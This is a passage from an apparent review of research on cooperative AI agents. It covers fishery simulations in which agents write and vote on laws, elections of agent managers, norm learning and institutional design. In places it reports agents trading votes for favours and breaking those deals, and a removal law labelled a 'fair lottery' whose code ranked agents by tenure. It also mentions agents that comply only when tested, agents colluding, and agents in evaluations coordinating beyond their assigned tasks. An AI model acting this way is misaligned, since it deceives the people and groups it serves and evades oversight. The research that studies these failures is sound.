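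The original limit became too strict once riders had emptied the nearby boxes, so starting with a higher limit might have worked as well as changing it. Being able to change a rule matters most when nobody knows the right value in advance. These agents also followed a formula for when to propose a change and didn't have to work out what was wrong.

### A fishery where agreements bind nobody

Language-model agents can propose rules that their designers never listed. *Cooperate or Collapse*, which tested whether universalisation helps agents share a resource, introduced a simulation called GovSim. In its best-known scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, unless fewer than five tons are left, in which case the fish population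 collapses. If the lake starts full, each agent can safely take 10 tons a month.

The researchers tested 15 models, all from 2024 or earlier, in this scenario and two similar ones. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. But when a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined four cooperating agents, the success rate fell to 33%. In one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. They had no other way to restrain it, because their agreements were not binding.

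### Laws written as code

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents make binding laws for the same kind of fishery. Each round of this version, GovSim-SelfGovern, has five steps:

1. **Fish.** Five agents choose their catches.
2. **Deliberate.** They discuss the state of the lake and possible rules.
3. **Write.** Each agent may propose one law, written as a short program. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents and a shared treasury, or remove an agent from the game.
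4. **Test.** Software runs the law on a copy of the game. If the law breaks a basic constraint, for example by creating resources from nothing, its author gets two chances to repair it.
5. **Vote.** Agents see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until they repeal or amend it.

In other experiments the rules stay in ordinary language. The agents in *Internal vs. External* (2026), for instance, review a written constitution alongside data on their society's performance, and may propose adding, modifying or repealing rules. Rehm argues that such rules either go unenforced or need software to translate them into a fixed set of actions, in which case the experimenter decides which rules are possible. Writing laws as code removes the translation step, although the experimenter still decides what a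 law can affect. Rehm's agents also can't change the majority-vote rule, so they have less control over their procedures than Pitt's.

The stock of fish follows the equation

Sₜ₊₁ = min(Cₜ₊₁, 2 × max(0, Sₜ − H)),

where S is the stock, C is the most the lake can hold and H is the total catch. If the agents take 50 units from a full lake of 100, the other 50 double and refill it. If they take 60, it recovers only to 80. Each agent needs seven units a round and starves if its catch and savings fall short, so five agents need 35.

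Rehm compared groups with and without lawmaking at three levels of scarcity. Each condition had 40 runs, five with each of eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. A run counts as a success if the group lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves:

| | Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch | Success without lawmaking | Success with lawmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
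| Duress | Falls to 65 | Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls to 56 | Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

Under duress, five agents can survive only if they save some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the lake eventually produces enough for only four.

Under abundance, nine more runs out of 40 succeeded with lawmaking than without it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3.5% of the time, but Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 21%. Four of the nine extra successes came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which never succeeded without lawmaking. Mistral Small 4 did worse with lawmaking. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with more runs, but it isn't firm evidence that lawmaking helps.

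### Why the agents voted down removals

Agents often proposed removing members when fish were scarce, but they rarely voted for it. They made 2,171 valid proposals across the three levels of scarcity. Laws whose test results named an agent for removal made up 17% of these proposals and passed 1.6% of the time, while limits on catches passed about 35% of the time. Rehm concludes that the vote was the main obstacle, since the agents had no trouble thinking of removal laws.

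Many of the rejected laws deserved to fail, though. Under fatal scarcity, a healthy lake could still feed four of the five agents, but 91 of the 118 proposals that named someone would have removed at least two. Only one of those 91 passed, and it removed four agents, including its author. It was described as a "fair lottery", but its code ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. That run was the only one counted as a success under fatal scarcity, because Rehm's measure doesn't count removed agents as having starved.

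Self-interest also affected how authors voted. They almost never named anyone in a removal law's code, so they often didn't know whom it would remove until it was tested. In the runs under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own law 66% of the time when the test showed it would remove only others, and 19% of the time when it showed the law would remove its author.

### What the ballot shows

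Removal laws did somewhat better if they took effect only in a later crisis, so Rehm tested this separately, using a law from one of the games. When the stock falls to a set level, this law limits everyone's catch and removes any agent that can't meet its needs. Approval was 8% when that level was above the current stock, so that the law applied at once and the ballot named the agent it would remove. Approval was 55% when the level was 10 units. The law then had no immediate effect, so the ballot named nobody, although it still included a summary or the full code.

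Most voters noticed the removal. About two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal when explaining their vote, as did 80% of those who saw the full code. Seeing the code lowered approval of both versions, to 4% and 35%, but the gap between them remained large.

However, the two versions differ in effect as well as presentation. One removes an agent immediately, while the other does so only if the stock falls to 10 units, which may never happen. In the actual games, agents passed 66 deferred removal laws, and removal followed in only 24 cases. A voter could therefore reasonably approve the deferred law and reject the immediate one.

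A follow-up experiment varied the timing and the naming separately:

| | Ballot names nobody | Ballot names the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Law removes an agent at once | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Law removes an agent only in a later crisis | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Within each row, the law is the same and only the ballot changes. Naming the agent lowered approval of the deferred law by 22 percentage points, mainly because of the voters who saw their own name. Their approval fell from 54% to 15%, while approval among voters who saw someone else's name fell from 56% to 51%. Timing had a larger effect than naming, but part of that effect comes from what the law does.

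Instructions could also change votes. In another test, agents voted on a law that would remove one named agent from a lake that could feed only four. With no extra instructions, agents approved their own removal 34% of the time. A note encouraging them to sacrifice themselves for the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5%. Rehm acknowledges that the first note also endorsed removals and promised a reward, so the increase can't be attributed to community spirit alone.

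More reassuringly, approval of removing another agent fell from 50% to 22.5%, averaged over all levels of scarcity, when a note stated that removal required a documented violation and a prior warning. The proposed law met neither condition, so the voters who changed their minds were applying the rule correctly.

### Savings, reasoning and a dictator

Rehm then changed one feature of the fatal-scarcity game at a time. The last column gives the average number of agents still in the game after 12 rounds, counting zero if the run ended early:

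| | Success | Average survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaking only | 2.5% | 0.45 |
| With a shared reserve | 27.5% | 1.40 |
| With extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.82 |
| With a dictator | 15.0% | 0.47 |

The shared reserve was a treasury that started with 100 units. At the lowest capacity, a healthy lake produces seven fewer units a round than five agents need, so the reserve could cover the gap for about 14 rounds, longer than the game lasts. The agents still had to fish sustainably and pass a law to distribute the money. The 11 successful runs all came from three of the eight models. Ten of those runs kept all five members, and proposals to remove anyone became rare.

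Some attempts to distribute the reserve failed because of how the software tested laws. Mistral Small 4 wrote a law that topped up poor agents' accounts but didn't deduct the money from the treasury. The law passed the test because no agent was poor at the time. Whenever it later triggered a payment, the software cancelled the payment for creating money from nothing. Running a law once on the current state of the game can't reveal errors in parts that don't yet apply, so a better test would also run it on several possible future states.

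When agents used extended reasoning to propose laws and vote, they passed 62% of all proposals, compared with 24% without it. They reduced the number of members in all 11 successful runs, but they seem to have removed more agents than necessary. In the 15 runs that ended with any agents left, an average of 2.2 remained, although a healthy lake could have fed four.

The dictator condition let one agent enact laws without a vote. The dictators' success rate was not clearly higher than that of groups that voted, which suggests that voting was not the only obstacle. The dictators also passed slightly fewer laws per run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the vote. When a group removes someone may also matter. All seven runs that removed someone in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later. However, the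 groups that removed someone early may have been in better condition from the start.

These results come from groups of five copies of the same model, and five of the eight models were their makers' smaller or faster versions. A vote among copies is a weak test of whether agents with different interests can agree on a law. The voting experiments had thousands of ballots, but each used a single law, so it is unclear how well the results apply to other laws.

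### Electing a manager

Groups can also keep their rules and choose who applies them. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* with a public goods game called the Hierarchical Game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round, contributions are multiplied by 1.6, and the instructions tell every agent to maximise its own earnings. A manager sees what each agent contributes and has 10 tokens for punishment and 10 for rewards. Each punishment token takes three tokens from another agent, and each reward token gives another agent three. In some versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds.

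The six models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3. Without a manager, agents contributed an average of 5.9 tokens if they couldn't communicate, 14.5 if they could send public messages and 9.5 if they could only send private ones. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that public messages create norms, while private messages allow side deals that nobody can enforce. Public messages also let everyone see the same promises, which brings the group closer to common knowledge of them.

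The least cooperative models contributed more often when they had a manager. The share of rounds in which Grok agents contributed anything rose from 16% to 100%, and for Alibaba's Qwen Plus it rose from zero to between 56% and 76%. Qwen agents still often promised more than they gave.

Some of these figures differed widely between two experiments that included the same condition, with no manager and no communication. Gemini agents contributed something 96% of the time in one and 55.5% in the other, while DeepSeek agents did so 64% and 97% of the time. Each setup had only two to five runs, and Seyedin and colleagues don't estimate the variation between runs. The large effects of public messages on Grok are probably real, but many of the smaller differences may not be.

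Voters rarely replaced a manager. Groups of identical models kept the same one in all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in four of 48. Seyedin and colleagues see this as a failure of democracy like those in human organisations. But in a group of copies, a new manager would probably have behaved much like the old one. In the mixed groups, agents already contributed in 99–100% of rounds under an elected manager, so voters had little reason to change managers. A fairer test would be to install a manager that punished contributors and check whether the others voted it out.

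When the manager received a salary of five tokens a round, agents based on every model except GPT-4o privately offered favours in exchange for votes during the campaigns, whereas only Claude and Qwen agents did so without the salary. Of the deals the researchers could follow to the end, both sides kept only 18%. Software classified these messages, and nobody has checked its classifications against human judgement. Some offers, such as promising to reward high contributors, could also help the group.

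The voting method also favoured the manager already in office, because challengers split the opposing votes and the candidate with the most votes won even without a majority. If a manager receives two of the five votes and three challengers receive one each, the manager stays. In a runoff, the other three voters could unite behind a single challenger. Unlike Pitt's agents, the agents in the Hierarchical Game cannot vote to adopt a runoff.

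## What follows for the design of cooperative AI

Anyone who sets AI agents to work together must decide, for example, whether the agents can change how they vote. Researchers disagree about what to design first. Some would train each agent to pick up the norms of whatever group it joins. Others would hold each system to agreed standards for its job, and still others would focus on the institutions in which agents meet. A developer could do all three, but each approach has weaknesses that matter more when a group's members are machines.

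### Agents that learn local norms

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, has made much of the case for norm-learning agents. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues against extracting people's values and building them into a system. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, she says human values are "not ground truth, they are the equilibrium", meaning that they arise from how members of a group respond to one another. She therefore considers a fixed document such as a constitution insufficient. An agent needs normative competence, which is the ability to notice a group's sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust.

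Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether current models have this ability. A newcomer joins five to nine other agents on a grid that represents a place such as a café. It has an errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The group has an arbitrary norm that nobody explains, for example that the queue must zigzag. Agents can break the norm, but a red cross then marks the offender for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer takes whatever rule it has inferred into new situations, where the shortest route always breaks the norm. It succeeds if it finishes the errand without a violation:

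| | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when given the norm, so its main difficulty was identifying the norm. The human result is the best of about four attempts at each norm, so it shows that the tasks are solvable but not how well people usually do.

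The models learned most from their own violations, less from seeing others sanctioned, and hardly anything from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol treated keeping a distance from members of other groups as a rule. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without penalty, but dropped it only after it was penalised itself. Fine-tuning a small model raised its success on unfamiliar norms from zero to 13.7% at best, but the model still learned almost nothing from other agents' behaviour. A larger model might benefit more.

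An agent may also copy a group without understanding which behaviour matters. *Reading the Room* (2026) found that language-model agents trying to join a group copied unnecessary behaviours, even under explicit penalties. Li and colleagues added an irrelevant habit to the other agents' behaviour and found less of this copying. GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook the habit for the norm, and it still succeeded every time on six of the eight norms. But Li and colleagues had chosen only norms that the model already handled perfectly.

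*Norms at a Price* (2026) objects to relying on training. An agent that always obeys a rule and one that obeys only when it detects a test earn the same score during training, so the score can't favour the first. For the most important prohibitions, the paper proposes removing the forbidden options from the system. For rules that need judgement, it proposes training and oversight.

### Preferences or norms?

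Many developers train models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the model for producing answers like the ones they chose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, although they can be useful evidence of what people value.

The theoretical case for preferences rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the system and all the people it serves have consistent preferences, which numbers called utilities can represent, and that they share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the system prefers any outcome that everybody prefers. It must then maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities:

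U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real preferences are often incomplete, change over time and depend on other people. Comparing one person's gain with another's also requires a moral judgement that the theorem doesn't supply. People's answers also depend on the question. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but not that it should write them. No company or government has much incentive to build a system that serves all of humanity impartially.

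One proposal is that each AI system should meet standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect its user's choices, admit when two options are hard to compare, and refuse to harm others. Some current training already works this way, because raters often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless rather than whether they personally like it.

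In the running example, if each agent served only its own user's wish for tokens, all of them would withhold. A role standard could instead require each agent to contribute as long as the others do. Every user would then be better off, and nobody would need to compare one user's satisfaction with another's. But a user could still gain by switching to an agent that ignores the standard, so somebody has to enforce it.

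People may also fail to agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that designers can ask what people would agree to if they negotiated, and that agreeing on a few rules is easier than agreeing on how to rank every outcome. They add that disagreement matters little when a system affects only its own user, but concede that it can be dangerous when systems harm others. People who agree on a standard must still interpret it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) notes that stakeholders can read the same norm differently, which may prevent them from agreeing on what a particular agent must do.

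### Seven principles for institutions

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues that well-behaved agents are not enough, because the same agents can produce very different results under different rules. The paper draws seven principles from Ostrom and from research on organisations and science, and illustrates them with scientific publishing by AI agents:

| Principle | Example |
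|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Operators earn credits for reviews and spend them on submissions |
| Others can challenge those in authority | Editors keep their position only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge whether a finding is sound, not whether it is important |
| Judgements are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families |
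| The group corrects its errors | Publication is provisional, and replications earn rewards |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals, and agents choose methods |
| The institution learns | Researchers compare alternative rules and revise them |

Each principle can backfire. Agents might write superficial reviews to collect credits, or trade favourable reviews with one another. Promoting editors for past performance might concentrate power among those who already have it.

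Törnberg therefore treats the principles as hypotheses. Researchers can test them more cleanly than Ostrom could, because they can put identical groups of agents under different rules, whereas no two villages are alike. Törnberg has set up a journal for AI agents, MoltJournal, which follows five of the principles, but the paper reports no results from it.

The proposals also overlap. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) calls for aligning agents and institutions together, and *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) includes normative competence and normative institutions in one research agenda.

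### When members can be copied or replaced

Reputation works only if others can recognise a member who has behaved badly. In the running example, even if the players see who withholds and expel that player immediately, its operator may be able to enter a copy under a new name before the next round. The operator would then gain 62.5 tokens every round and lose nothing from the expulsions. The group could demand a deposit and keep it when it expels an agent. Withholding would stop paying once the deposit exceeded 62.5 tokens, although honest newcomers would have to pay the deposit too. Törnberg would instead hold the person or organisation that runs the agents accountable, so that a new copy inherits its operator's record.

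Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five reviewers each misjudge 10% of cases and decide by majority. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, so the other four reviewers add nothing. Using different model families helps only as far as those families make different mistakes. The same problem could affect norm-learning agents. If several copies join a group and misread its norm in the same way, each may take the others' behaviour as confirmation.

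Finally, a sanction works only if it changes what the agent does. In a human group, punishing one person can teach everyone who sees it, but the models in *NormGym* learned much less from other agents' penalties than from their own. A group of such agents might have to sanction each member separately. An operator who restores an agent from an earlier saved state erases whatever it has learned from sanctions since then. Fining the operator may work better, since the operator can change every copy at once. Removing the forbidden option doesn't depend on the agent's response, but developers can do this only for actions they can specify in advance.

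### How and how fast groups reach cooperation

Most experiments on cooperation report where a group ends up. Barfuss and colleagues argue that researchers should also study how it gets there and how long that takes.

They illustrate this with a mathematical model of two learning agents that play a public goods game in an environment that can collapse. Each agent that withholds its contribution adds 10 percentage points to the chance of collapse. After a collapse, both agents lose 5 points per step until the environment recovers, which has a 1% chance at each step. The agents' discount factor measures how much weight they give future rewards. At 0.8, for example, a reward counts for 80% as much if it comes one step later.

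The agents always learn to withhold when the discount factor is below 0.7 and to cooperate when it is above 0.85. Between these values, the result depends on their starting points. Learning also slows near this region, taking roughly ten times as long at about 0.75 as at high discount factors. In one case, two pairs of agents with almost identical starting points seemed to have settled after about 180 steps. They stayed there for more than 200 steps, and then one pair moved to cooperation and the other to withholding. A developer who stopped testing at step 300 would have missed the difference.

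The group's history matters too. When the researchers slowly raised the discount factor, the agents switched to cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation lasted until 0.7. At 0.75, the same agents could therefore be cooperating or withholding, depending on whether the discount factor had been rising or falling.

This suggests that a temporary incentive could establish cooperation that lasts after the incentive ends, but also that a group may not recover when a harmful change is reversed. The drivers who did not go back to giving way after losing automatic steering may be a human example of this failure to recover. The model describes two idealised learners, so its thresholds cannot be used to predict how language-model agents would behave. It still gives reason to run tests of those agents for longer, start them from different conditions, and change incentives in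 both directions.

### Fair agents that cannot agree

A group may also fail because its members disagree about which form of cooperation is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use a game in which two agents choose at the same time between options B and S:

| | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 |
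| Both choose S | 2 | 2 |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 |

An agent that wants the largest total chooses B, which yields 5 points instead of 4. One that wants to help whoever is worse off chooses S, where the lower payoff is 2 instead of 1. If both agents follow a coin toss they can both see, they average 3 and 1.5 points, which maximises the product of their payoffs, another common standard of fairness.

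Two companies could each train a fair-minded, even generous, agent and still end up with nothing. If agent 1 wants to help the worse-off player and agent 2 wants the largest total, each chooses the option that favours the other, and both get zero.

Stastny and colleagues trained learning agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated with unfamiliar partners. In bargaining games, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that shared their standard of fairness, and much worse with partners that had a different one. In one game, agents mistook partners with a different standard of fairness for defectors and punished them.

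To fix this, the researchers give an agent several acceptable standards. The agent switches when its partner seems to be following another standard on its list, and punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. Pairs then failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no standard.

But others can exploit a flexible agent. If agent 1 accepts either standard and agent 2 insists on S, agent 1 always gets 2 points instead of 4. Each company therefore has a reason to supply a stubborn agent and hope the other's is flexible, but if both do this, their agents get nothing.

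Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could discuss which principle to use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to ask what the two sides would agree to may not settle the choice, because the answer depends on which standard of fair bargaining one starts with. An institution could require a coin toss whenever agents cannot agree on a principle. The companies would still have to accept that rule, but only once instead of in every negotiation. The experiments made the problem easier than it would be in practice, since each agent knew exactly what the other stood to gain.

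### Cooperation at other people's expense

Better cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Suppose each token in the running example's pot also costs outsiders 0.6 tokens, perhaps through pollution. If all four players contribute everything, they gain 200 tokens in total, but outsiders lose 240. The norms and sanctions that keep the players contributing then do more harm than good, and a newcomer with perfect normative competence would learn to contribute too.

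*Aligned with Whom* (2022) calls a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals also fit those of society, including the people its actions affect. Four directly aligned agents could produce the loss of 240 tokens. The paper separates two causes of such failures. Operators may break existing norms, which better enforcement would help with. Or a new AI capability may cause a kind of harm that no existing norm covers, which requires new rules.

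Collusion is the most familiar example. Pricing algorithms can keep prices high without an agreement, and agents that can negotiate could also form a cartel deliberately. The Centre for Human Progress project plans to judge the norms agents develop against explicit standards of fairness.

A group of agents may also adopt an aim that none of their operators wanted. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations coordinated with one another and pursued shared objectives beyond their assigned tasks, although they were supposed to work in isolation. Törnberg concludes that researchers should measure what a group can achieve separately from whether it keeps to the aims people have set. Making agents' activities more visible helps people check them, but it can also help agents coordinate without permission.

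A role standard that forbids harming outsiders would help in the pollution example if each agent could see the damage. But if hundreds of agents each caused a little of it, they might not notice any harm that they should refuse to cause. Someone outside the group would then have to monitor the agents' combined effect and have the power to stop them.

### Which rules should people control?

Ostrom's three levels of rules offer one way to divide authority between people and agents. Agents could change operational rules, such as how large a fine should be, while people kept control of constitutional ones. Törnberg takes roughly this view, arguing that people should decide what a group of agents is for and which risks are acceptable, while agents decide how to pursue those aims. The people who make these decisions should answer to those affected. Experiments can test whether agents keep to an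 aim, but not whether the aim is legitimate.

Researchers differ on how firmly to fix the rules. *Norms at a Price* would make the most important prohibitions impossible to break, so agents could not vote them away. Hadfield wants agents to adapt as human norms change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want adaptable systems, and suggest that AI could help people negotiate new norms. These positions are partly compatible, because an agent can adapt to rules that people change without having the power to change them itself. However, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* points out that developers have not yet found a way for agents to adapt to new norms while keeping the formal guarantees established during development.

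Even if people fix the top-level rules, agents can defeat their purpose through lower-level ones. Suppose people require the four players to put at least 300 tokens into the pot each round, but let them write all other rules. The players could vote to take the tokens back right after they are counted. In GovSim-SelfGovern, a group that removed four of its five members still counted as a success. People therefore also need to control how success is measured.

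Someone must also be accountable for the harm that agents cause. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses legal systems for registering and identifying autonomous agents. An AI Frontiers article based on an August 2026 workshop proposes agent IDs that would let investigators trace harm to a responsible party, and considers the possibility that AI systems might one day be able to sue and be sued. Törnberg places responsibility on human or organisational operators, and wants records of what each agent did and which model it used.

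Tracing an action to an operator doesn't settle how to divide the blame for harm that several agents caused together. In the pollution example, a quarter of the tokens could be traced to each of the four agents, but each operator could say its agent was only following the group's norm. If the law made every operator pay for the 60 tokens of damage its own agent caused, full cooperation would leave each with 90 tokens, less than the 100 they would have if nobody contributed. The operators would then no longer want their agents to cooperate.
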